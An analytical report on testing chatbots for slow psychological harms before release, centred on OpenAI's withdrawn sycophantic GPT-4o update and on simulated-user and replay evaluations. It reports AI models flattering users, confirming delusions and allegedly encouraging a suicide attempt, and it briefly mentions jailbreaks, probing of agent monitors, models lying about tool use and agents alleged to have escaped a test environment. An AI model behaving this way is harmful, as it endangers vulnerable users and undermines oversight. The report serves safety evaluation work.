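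If heavy users are more often in trouble, it makes sense for a developer to check on them, even before knowing whether heavy use is the cause. The cause matters when the developer chooses a remedy. A time limit would help if long use causes the trouble, but it could take away some comfort from a person whose real problem is a breakup.

### Whether memory makes a difference

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive or harder to leave as it gets more information about its user. For five days, 992 people had a daily conversation of 15 to 20 minutes with a chatbot about relationships. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire, and a third's received no information about them.

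People's views of the AI changed over the five days, including how competent, useful and close to them it seemed. These changes came mostly from repeated use, and also occurred in people whose model had no information about them. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and sought advice.

Kirk and colleagues also found that giving a model access to earlier conversations mostly made no difference, although people saw the model as slightly more like a friend. This may be partly because warmth alone makes people feel known. Among people whose models had no memory, those who used relationship-seeking models rated them as considerably more personalised than those who used colder models. The chatbots in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial also had no memory of earlier conversations, and their users still became less satisfied with other people.

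A test with new accounts is therefore better than it may seem for measuring average effects over a few weeks. The evidence does not extend to people whose chatbot has stored a year of personal disclosures, or to people with delusions whose chatbot keeps bringing those delusions up. OpenAI has seen memory sometimes make flattery worse, which is a reason to test these cases separately.

### Reports of delusion and suicide

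Severe harms are known mostly from individual cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders began receiving puzzling emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. The New York Times later found nearly 50 people who had experienced mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, according to an extract in Information for Practice's *‘ChatGPT Psychosis’* (2025). Altman wrote that "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states" could have serious problems.

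*Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes similar cases, in which people became convinced after long conversations that they had made a scientific breakthrough, uncovered a conspiracy or gained supernatural powers. Nearly all of those cases involved ChatGPT, but it is also the most widely used chatbot, so this doesn't mean it is more dangerous than its rivals. "AI psychosis" is not a formal diagnosis. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025) cites mental-health experts who agree that the stories are anecdotal and deserve study.

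A developer cannot calculate a rate of harm from fifty cases, because reporters hear about only some cases and some of these people might have had a crisis anyway. The cases are more useful for deciding what to test. If a transcript contains replies that confirm a user's delusion, the developer can check whether a new model gives similar replies at the same point in the conversation.

The trials were too small to find such rare cases, and most of them involved only short conversations. Researchers also have a duty to protect participants, which can mean removing the behaviour they might want to study. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotion in a conversation, so they rewrote its instructions before the main trial. That was the right decision, but as a result the main trial provides little evidence about a model that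 does escalate. The short pilot was able to reveal this problem because the escalation was visible in the transcripts.

Some users are developing an unhealthy relationship with the chatbot but are less severely affected than the hospital cases. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants liked the model less over time but became more upset about conversations ending. They regard this pattern as a sign of developing dependence, though it is not a diagnosis. They estimated that one more person would show the pattern for every 11 who discussed emotional subjects with a relationship-seeking model rather than politics with a colder one. The pattern is common enough for a trial to study, and tracking it might give a developer earlier warning than waiting for a crisis.

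### Applying the six questions

The table lists answers to the questions for eight harms. The answers follow from trials where those exist. For loss of skills, in which people become worse at a task because AI has been doing it for them, the answers are judgements about what a test would require.

| Harm | Time to appear | Length of conversation | Memory or history | Vulnerable group | Valid measure | Victim |
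|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber misuse | None; the ability is already there, but may take weeks to find | One reply to a task lasting many hours | Not needed | Few misusers, whom testers can imitate | Good: whether the model's help works | Third parties |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) | None, though finding one can take weeks | One message to many | Rarely needed | Few misusers, whom testers can imitate | Good: whether the model complies | Usually third parties |
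| Sycophancy | None for the replies; weeks for some effects on people | One reply | Not needed, but can make it worse | Most users meet it | Good for replies, weaker for effects | User, and people close to them |
| Reinforced delusions | Uncertain; probably days to months | Usually long | Probably adds to the risk | Very small | Partial: experts can judge replies, but diagnosis takes a clinician | User, sometimes family |
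| Suicide risk in long chats | Hours for weakened safeguards; possibly months for the person | Long | May add to the risk | Very small | Good for replies; deaths are too rare to count in a trial | User |
| Emotional reliance | Weeks or months | Many separate conversations | Not needed for milder effects | Small for severe cases | Partial: questionnaires and contact with friends | User, sometimes friends and family |
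| Loss of skills | Probably months | Repeated use | Not needed | Probably learners and people who practise less | Good if people can take a test without AI | User, and people who rely on their work |
| Drift in beliefs | One conversation for some beliefs, weeks for others | Short or long | Small effect so far | Potentially most users | Good with surveys and a comparison group | User, and society if many people change |

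For sycophancy, delusions and suicide risk, testers can quickly observe a chatbot's replies but not their effects on people. A developer can test the replies instead of the effects if there is good evidence connecting the two. For sycophancy, the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues provides some of that evidence. They gave people a chatbot with a known style of reply and measured what happened to them.

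Emotional reliance is harder to test for quickly, because a person can become reliant on a chatbot even if every reply is acceptable. Similarly, a user may lose programming skills over six months even if all the code the model writes is excellent. To find out, testers would have to give the same person a task without the AI before and after those six months.

Beliefs can change slowly or quickly. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people's political views more extreme or made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. A one-day test could easily cover such an effect. The general belief that AI is conscious changed detectably only after repeated conversations, so a single test of "belief drift" would not cover both.

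### When a dangerous capability takes weeks to find

The two rows on misuse and jailbreaks don't fit a division of harms into fast technical ones and slow psychological ones, because dangerous capabilities can also take weeks to observe. METR ran out of time before it could establish the limits of o1-preview's abilities, and one of its employees spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents.

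Testers spend these weeks searching for a capability or weakness that existed on the first day, and a lucky tester might have found it that afternoon. Emotional reliance can't be found on the first day, because no participant has become reliant yet. A developer can tell the two situations apart by asking whether twice as many testers would finish in about half the time. They might come close in a search, although some steps have to follow one another, but adding testers would not shorten a test for emotional reliance.

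The difference matters most after a developer changes the model. Testers who spent weeks finding a successful attack can record it and try it on the next version within hours, though that version may also have new weaknesses. If a trial finds that a chatbot makes people reliant on it, the developer can alter the chatbot in a day but needs another group of people and another month or more to learn whether the change worked.

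A few tests of dangerous capabilities have the same difficulty. For example, a developer might want to know whether a model can teach beginners to do a laboratory procedure. The beginners need time to practise, and if the procedure involves growing cells, the cells need time to grow. Hiring more beginners would make the result more precise but would not shorten the study. A developer with four weeks before launch would have to begin the study with an earlier version of the model, just as it would for a study of emotional reliance.

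## Deciding whether lack of time caused the gap

Testers may miss a harm because they had too few days to finish, but they can also miss it with plenty of time if the testing programme left it out. In other cases, somebody may have given a warning and the company launched anyway because delay was costly. These problems need different remedies, because extra weeks will not reveal a harm that nobody is looking for, and a new test achieves little if leaders ignore its result.

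It helps to imagine changing one condition at a time. Would the same testers, using the same tests, have found the harm with another month? Would they have found it by the original date if someone had told them to look for it? Would the company still have launched if it had lost nothing by delaying?

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | Testers started a planned test late or left it unfinished; they asked for more days; the same methods exposed the harm soon afterwards | A quick test would have exposed the harm; the company had already had months to notice it |
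| Too narrow a scope | No release test covered the harm; programmes with more time missed it too | A tester reported this particular harm before launch |
| Incentives overrode a warning | Someone gave a dated warning; the people who decided knew of it; popularity or growth outweighed it | The warning was too vague to act on; the company has delayed other launches over similar warnings |

HealthCare.gov fits the first row because CMS planned an end-to-end test but did not complete it. CrowdStrike fits the second because its process never included a trial of a few minutes on working computers.

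People close to a failure also tend to favour one explanation. A company may prefer to admit that it lacked a test, because that sounds like an honest oversight. A plaintiff's lawyer may stress how short the testing was, because haste looks careless. Former safety staff may best remember the warnings that leaders ignored. A statement is most credible when it goes against the interest of the person making it.

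### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case for comparing the three explanations. OpenAI published two accounts of it, and New York Times reporters later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees about the company's handling of ChatGPT.

In late March, OpenAI released an update that staff called GG. Engineers then built many candidates for the next one, each trained slightly differently. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety and A/B tested them with some users. Users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day, according to four employees.

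HH's good scores suggest that the gap came from the tests' narrow scope. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no release test for sycophancy, so flattery could not lower HH's scores. Another month of the same tests would have produced much the same results.

The A/B result is harder to interpret because OpenAI has not published how long the test ran. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This admission is the best evidence that time mattered. In a longer test, users might have tired of constant praise.

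HH's early appeal might not have worn off enough to change the result, though. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer chatbots' early lead in engagement shrank over a month but did not disappear. If HH had followed the same pattern, it would have won a month-long test by a smaller margin. A version that made people dependent could even have looked better on daily return as the test went on.

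Before the launch, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH. One member told the reporters that HH felt off because it did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy.

OpenAI's account is milder. It said that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off" and that some were more worried about a change in tone and style, but that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Vague unease would suggest that testers needed a better test, but if they discussed sycophancy by name, they had probably already found the problem. The two accounts could both be accurate if the Slack discussion never reached the formal review. OpenAI has not published the dated messages that would settle the question.

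Either way, OpenAI knew that experienced testers had doubts. It decided to launch because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. That admission is strong evidence that OpenAI overrode a warning, since the company could have blamed only the missing test.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Complaints started right away. One person jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes another user who talked to the model for an hour and found it insisting that they were a divine messenger.

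By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring GG, which took about 24 hours. Meanwhile, teams gathered in a temporary war room to look for the cause.

These dates are evidence that lack of time did not cause the gap. The flattery was obvious in single replies, so a tester asked to look for it could have found it in an afternoon. Public use over the weekend brought in many more people, but it also let them explain what they disliked, which the A/B test's ratings and usage figures could not show.

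Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and these included GG, the version that OpenAI restored. By then, hundreds of millions of people had been using GG for about a month, and OpenAI's leaders had been receiving strange emails from users since March, but this had not led the company to withdraw it. OpenAI restored GG anyway because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

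No published account of HH mentions a fixed launch date, an unfinished test or a tester who asked for more time. The best explanation is that HH scored well because the tests were narrow, and that the launch went ahead because OpenAI overrode a warning. The return to GG also shows that OpenAI would accept some known sycophancy to keep gains elsewhere.

### Commercial pressure or trust in numbers

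An overridden warning does not prove that the company put profit first. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) that people mistook an error in training and measurement for malice. He estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. Nearly all of them looked good for HH, and researchers are used to trusting measurements over a feeling. He says OpenAI had made its training more complicated faster than it had extended its tests.

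Lambert also talked to people who train chatbot behaviour at several AI companies, and concluded that keeping users coming back was not "remotely on their radar". That may be true of the staff who trained the models. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries, writing six months later with many more interviews inside OpenAI, found that the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, had introduced such measures in 2023 and recalled that some colleagues found this controversial.

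The two accounts are compatible. An engineer can choose HH in good faith because it wins on the agreed measures, even when commercial pressure has influenced which measures the company agreed on. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the return rate as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. That is reasonable for most users, but a high return rate could also come from a product that a lonely person finds hard to leave.

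The measure still mattered to OpenAI in October 2025. After the company had released a safer default model, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. These events came too late to explain a decision made in April, but they make it harder to believe that growth had no influence on how OpenAI judged its models.

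### Tests and research that already existed

The lack of a sycophancy test had little to do with the time before HH's launch. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists Anthropic's collection among the public tests OpenAI could have used. A developer can run a stored set of questions in hours.

In 2023, Anthropic also published tests of models trained to predict human preferences. On 266 common misconceptions, the models often favoured a convincingly written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. Two years later, OpenAI added a similar signal, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, to HH's training. It believes that this weakened another signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

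Anthropic competes with OpenAI for customers, so its example suggests that competition does not make such a test impossible. But Anthropic's researchers built the test in 2022, before the company had a public chatbot to rush out. Anthropic also relies less than OpenAI on a mass consumer audience. And many of the test's questions check whether a model adopts the user's political or philosophical opinions, so HH might have passed them and still praised a bad business plan.

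OpenAI had even longer to think about emotional reliance. In 2020 its staff examined Replika, a companion app that used an OpenAI model, after distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, asked the model about eating disorders and suicide, and it sometimes gave disturbingly detailed guidance. She later said that some of the harm from chatbots designed to keep people coming back had been foreseen.

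The warning signs returned in May 2024, when outside testers with early access to ChatGPT's new voice mode thanked the chatbot more often. Some told it "I'll miss you" at the end of testing. OpenAI began its research with MIT that autumn. When HH came out, about eleven months after the voice tests, the company had still not made its work on emotional reliance part of the release process.

Eleven months is far longer than any testing window OpenAI has disclosed, so the company had time to decide that reliance belonged in its release tests. The practical difficulty was that a month-long study of 981 people shows how to investigate reliance but does not supply a pass mark for the next update. Someone still had to choose a measure, set a limit and decide that a bad result could delay a launch.

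### Harms outside the frontier safety frameworks

A developer's frontier safety framework deliberately covers only some risks. OpenAI's original version, from December 2023, tracked four: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion, meaning a model's ability to convince people to change their beliefs or act on them. OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked risks on April 15, 2025, ten days before HH reached all users. It planned to handle persuasion through its rules against political manipulation and by investigating misuse.

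The removal probably made no difference to HH, although the timing looks bad. OpenAI ran its severe-risk evaluations on models that might be among the most capable, and HH was an update to a model almost a year old. A test of whether a chatbot can change someone's vote also does not measure whether it flatters them. GG is further evidence, because it came out even though persuasion was still on the list.

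Persuasion does not appear to have returned, since the reported ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 do not include it.

The rules for choosing risks make it hard for slow harms to qualify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI includes a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Emotional reliance could fail two of these conditions however long testers had to study it. It is hard to measure, and because it develops over weeks and may be reversible, it may be neither instantaneous nor irremediable.

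A harm can also be mild for most people and still affect a great many. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. This attachment may not harm them, but a rule designed for sudden catastrophes gives a developer little reason to find out how many are worse off.

Other companies' frameworks have similar limits. Stelling and colleagues, from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria. Nine companies monitored only two to four areas of risk, and most did not explain why they chose those areas over others. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover kinds of risk not already on its list. Anthropic's framework had the highest overall score, at 34%.

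Those scores measure documents against an ideal borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and a company may do more or less than it promises. SaferAI also scored a framework that it had helped the Emirati company G42 write, and Anthropic has since replaced the framework that the study scored. Even so, Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four areas that SaferAI recommends, including harmful manipulation. It competes directly with OpenAI, so competition cannot fully explain why others left manipulation out.

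A reasonable argument for a short list is that staff can examine a few catastrophic risks properly and leave ordinary behaviour to other procedures. This works only if those procedures are strong enough. After the rollback, OpenAI admitted that its review of general behaviour, the area where HH failed, had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the tracked risks.

### What the lawsuits allege

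Plaintiffs in many of the lawsuits against OpenAI blame a lack of time. These suits mostly concern the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, when OpenAI ran its severe-risk tests in one week. NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* reports that plaintiffs in most of the private suits accuse the company of deliberately compressing months of safety testing into that week to beat Google, despite internal warnings that the model was dangerously sycophantic.

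Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), one of the fuller accounts, alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, until Altman learned that Google would present its Gemini model on May 14. He then allegedly ordered a launch for May 13 and personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. Lines, who has bipolar disorder, alleges that GPT-4o reinforced his belief that he was Jesus and encouraged a suicide attempt, which he survived.

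A complaint presents one side's case, and parts of this one go beyond its sources. It gives no source for the claim that Altman personally overruled the safety staff. It also cites an April 2025 Financial Times article when it applies the words "reckless" and "recipe for disaster" to the testing of GPT-4o, but the tester in that article was talking about o3, which was released almost a year after GPT-4o.

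Even if every statement about the schedule is true, the schedule may not have caused the injury. The one-week tests concerned catastrophes such as weapons and cyberattacks, so another five months of testing might have revealed nothing about delusions. By the time of Lines' crisis in February and March 2025, OpenAI had updated GPT-4o several times, and the complaint connects the change in his conversations with those updates. A court would have to ask which version he was using and what a reasonable test of that version would have found.

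Several governments have made similar accusations. On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint, as quoted in Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, repeats the allegations about the single week and Altman overruling staff. It also quotes the preparedness team's admission that the process had been "squeezed", but that quote comes from the same press interviews as earlier accounts, so it is not a second source.

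Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also alleges that some safety reviews never took place. It says that in December 2022 Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved features of the forthcoming GPT-4, and that the board then learned the panel had not approved some of them. Florida relies heavily on an April 2026 New Yorker article for this account. The Lines complaint cites testimony from the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and Altman, in which former board member Helen Toner said that Altman had decided to launch GPT-4 Turbo without a review by the company's safety board. If these accounts are accurate, they support the view that incentives overrode the safety process. A longer testing window would not help if leaders can skip the review.

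On October 14, 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the complaints, which the same outside lawyers helped to prepare, so the suits are closer to one set of allegations than to eight separate investigations. They accuse OpenAI of moving from one release to the next with insufficient safety testing, and of using sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to keep people engaged. Either haste or bad incentives could help the states' case, so they do not have to choose between the two.

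Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later that month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California's suit, filed in November, concerns AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment and attacked other companies' computers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The complaint does not address psychological harm, but it is a reminder that testing can itself be dangerous, so more testing is not automatically safer.

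OpenAI denies that it neglects safety. In reply to the eight states, it pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections, and said that no system could be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In a separate case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company has asked a federal court to dismiss the claims. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. OpenAI did not say in either reply how long it tested for psychological harm.

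None of the accounts from autumn 2026 reports a ruling on whether short testing caused a user's injury. California courts have brought many of the private suits together in San Francisco as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, and in October Tech Justice Law (2026) expected three more to join. If the cases continue, plaintiffs can demand internal documents. The most useful ones would answer Georgetown Law's open questions about HH: who approved the release, what score would have stopped it, and what the company did with testers' reports.

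### Drugs approved just before a deadline

To measure how often deadlines lead to harm, researchers need many decisions made under the same kind of deadline, because single cases cannot show this. Drug approval provides such decisions. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency has aimed to finish most reviews by a set date.

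Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals clustered in the weeks before the FDA's review deadlines. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. They also had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

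Few drugs are withdrawn, so the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the effect could be small or very large. FDA officials disputed the data in the same journal a few months later. Carpenter and colleagues published a correction and stood by their conclusion.

Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and so be more likely to still be under review as the deadline approaches. Their difficulty, rather than the deadline, could then explain the later problems. The comparison partly addresses this objection because it includes drugs approved after the deadline, whose reviews took longer still, but it cannot rule the objection out because nobody assigned drugs to review dates at random.

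Later research supports the original finding. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter and three other colleagues, 2012) again linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines might interfere with discussion late in a review. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li, 2021) examined informal deadlines in several countries. Approvals surged in December, at month-ends and before major holidays, and drugs approved then had more reported adverse effects, including deaths.

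This is the best quantitative evidence that a deadline can make a safety decision worse, but it applies to only one part of AI testing, the review of results. Companies finish their main clinical trials before the FDA begins its review, so the deadline shortens the time for reading and discussing evidence, not for collecting it. An FDA deadline therefore cannot explain why a trial never measured a particular side effect. The closest match at OpenAI is the Safety Advisory Group's review of GPT-4o in May 2024. The preparedness team had warned that the group would have little time to study the results.

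A similar study of AI models would compare the problems that appeared after release in models with short and long testing windows. Developers would first have to publish how long those windows were. Even then, the comparison would be difficult because there have been far fewer major model releases than drug approvals, and later models differ from earlier ones in many ways besides the length of testing.

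### What another month would have changed

If OpenAI had delayed HH by a month and changed nothing else, GG would have stayed in use and staff would have repeated tests that did not measure sycophancy. The A/B test would have recorded more ratings and return visits, which might have strengthened the case for launch. The Model Behavior team would have had more time to object, but the company already knew about the team's doubts and had chosen to trust the test results.

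This is a strong argument that more time alone would have done little. It applies to any harm missing from a testing programme, and GG shows that it is not just hypothetical. On this view, campaigners should ask which harms the tests cover and who can stop a launch, rather than demand longer testing windows.

The argument is weaker for harms that testers are already trying to find. The Lines complaint cites a person involved in testing GPT-4, who told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the work. METR similarly did not finish its search for the limits of o1-preview. A fixed list of tests would have missed some of what those testers found by continuing to explore, and open-ended exploration might also reveal a psychological harm that wasn't on the list.

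Deadlines also help decide which tests get built. OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests when it released HH, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but they were not ready. The company was making a major update to GPT-4o roughly every ten weeks. If the same people prepare launches and design new tests, the tests are easier to postpone because they usually have no fixed date. After a year of this, the programme may contain only tests that fit into a few days. Its scope is then partly the result of earlier deadlines, even if it looks like a deliberate decision.

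This reply is plausible, and it would explain why research on emotional reliance could exist for months without affecting a release. But there is little direct evidence for it. No published account shows that OpenAI moved staff from the sycophancy tests to a launch, or that a manager postponed the tests to meet a deadline. The company's later behaviour also suggests that deadlines did not make the tests impossible. It added tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance after the public failure of HH, while competition remained intense, so a change in priorities was enough to get them built.

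The year before HH's launch therefore probably mattered most, because OpenAI could have used it to build a sycophancy test and decide that a bad result would block a release. If internal records show that staff proposed such a test in 2024 and managers put it off because of a launch, then deadlines did cause the gap, months before anyone began testing HH. If nobody proposed it, or if managers rejected it because the results might have hurt growth, a slower release schedule would not have closed the gap.

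## Testing for slow harms before a fixed release date

A safety team that can't move a launch date can still choose how to use the days before it. It must first decide which harms to look for before launch and which can wait. For harms that develop slowly, it then needs a substitute for weeks of use. Every substitute leaves something out, so the team also has to know what a good result doesn't cover.

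### Ranking the harms

Safety standards define risk by a harm's probability and severity. Ziosi and colleagues note that ranking risks helps an organisation decide where to put its resources. When the release date is fixed, it also matters whether anyone can undo the harm and whether a later stage could catch it before many people are hurt.

Testing for an irritating tone can wait until after release, because the harm is mild, users complain about it within a day, and the developer can restore the old version. Testing whether the model helps with building a weapon should come before release, because nobody can take the instructions back. Suicide risk also belongs near the top of the list, since a later stage might reveal it only through a death. Emotional reliance is harder to rank. Many cases are probably mild and may ease when the person uses the chatbot less, but a lost friendship can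 take years to rebuild.

Teams can easily abuse the question of whether a harm can be left to a later stage. They may leave emotional reliance to monitoring after launch when nobody has built a monitor for it. The answer should count as yes only if a named person will measure the harm by a stated date and the developer can still withdraw the model. Developers that let people download their models cannot withdraw them, so they can leave very little to later stages.

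Developers rarely publish how much staff time their tests take, so most figures in days for the methods below are estimates.

### Simulated users

One way to test for slow harms is to have a second language model play the user. The Decoder describes one such test, Spiral-Bench, which runs 30 conversations of 20 turns each. Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" who may chase conspiracy theories or show manic behaviour, and GPT-5 scores each of the tested model's replies.

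*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) introduces psychosis-bench, a set of 16 test cases with 12 turns each. The benchmark scores how far a model confirms a delusion, whether the model helps with something harmful, and whether it steps in to protect the user. In *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Hong, Byun and colleagues count how many turns pass before a model gives way to a user's opinion.

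A computer can run hundreds of these conversations overnight. Writing suitable characters and checking a sample of the scores by hand might take a week the first time and a day or two for later models.

The results depend on how the model is accessed. Researchers usually test a model through its API, a connection meant for software, while most people use an app or website. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns. For half of them, research assistants copied Kimi K2's messages into ChatGPT by hand.

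GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT. For GPT-5 the difference was smaller and went the other way, so a developer can't apply a standard correction to API results. GPT-5 still scored as the safer model in both settings. Simulated users may therefore be better for comparing two models than for measuring either one, though 14 conversations per setting is a small sample. The scoring was also uncertain, as the two human graders' scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41.

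A developer can avoid the API problem by running its simulated users through the finished product, including its memory feature and system prompt.

### How far simulated users predict real ones

Researchers can make a simulated user more lifelike by basing it on a real person. *AI Psychosis* (2026) built simulated users from people's Reddit posts and had each one talk to three models for 34 turns. The researchers had no chatbot conversations by the same people, so they could not check whether those people would have replied the same way.

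Thirty-four turns is also far shorter than the heaviest real use, which can exceed 200 messages a day for more than a year. A simulated user writes about feeling dependent only if its instructions call for it.

In October 2025, six months after withdrawing the GPT-4o update that it had never tested for sycophancy, OpenAI announced that it was adding emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. It scored two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area and estimated how much the model's behaviour had improved in real use. The test results and the estimates can be roughly compared, although the test used stored conversations instead of simulated users.

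| Area | Acceptable replies in the test, older version | Acceptable replies in the test, newer version | Fall in bad replies in the test | Estimated fall in bad replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | About 80% |

The fall in the test is calculated from the two scores. For emotional reliance, bad replies dropped from 50% to 3%, a fall of 94%. The test showed the right direction in all three areas but overstated the improvement in two. This is encouraging, but both sets of figures depend on OpenAI's own definition of a bad reply. The emotional-reliance test checks only for content that OpenAI's policies forbid, so neither column shows whether anyone became less emotionally reliant.

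OpenAI checked every reply when it tested GPT-6 Astra with simulated users. Its standard tests check only the last reply, so they can miss a model that breaks a rule halfway through a conversation and then recovers. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

The mental-health section of one Anthropic system card from June 2026 covers suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating, but has no heading for emotional reliance. In an earlier test, Anthropic reported that its three then newest models responded appropriately to 98.6% to 99.3% of artificial requests involving clear risk. Scores so close to 100% make it hard to tell whether the next model is better.

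These quick tests can still lead to changes before a launch. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the models had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm. Changes to the system prompt on claude.ai largely dealt with this and some child-safety problems. Changing a system prompt takes far less time than further training, but it protects only people who use that product, because companies that build their own apps on the model write their own prompts.

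### Replaying past conversations

The replay method that OpenAI used on its staff's coding tasks also works with ordinary chats. The new model rewrites the last reply in a real conversation with an older model. This helps test for harms that develop slowly, because the conversation may already contain hundreds of messages. A tester can see within seconds how the new model would respond at message 400.

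OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes building the system as a one-time effort, after which the developer can reuse it for each model. Once the system is ready, a team might need a day or two of computing and several days to read the worst replies. A team without such a system could hardly build one in the last weeks before a launch.

OpenAI used this method to predict how often several GPT-5 models would misbehave in 20 ways, such as lying about their use of tools. Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate it later measured. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues looked at types of forbidden content whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual set of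 difficult prompts did so in seven.

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were less impressive. Overall, they were no more accurate than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, and one forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the real product, which engineers can reduce.

Ordinary replay will also miss rare problems. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI estimates that about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a model answered 5% of those messages badly, the bad answers would make up about one in 200,000 of all messages, which is at the limit of what replay can detect.

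Testers can look for slow harms before a release date by using conversations in which people were already in trouble. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 people who had reported psychological harm. The researchers replayed each excerpt one user message at a time and had another model check the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. Delusional behaviour appeared in 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies and 64.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Newer and larger models were not consistently better.

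Most excerpts had about 20 messages. When the researchers added the 350 preceding messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A team that replays only short excerpts may make its model look safer than it is. Using whole conversations takes more time and raises privacy problems. Eight researchers checked the short excerpts by hand for names and other identifying details, but judged that they could not do this reliably for the long ones.

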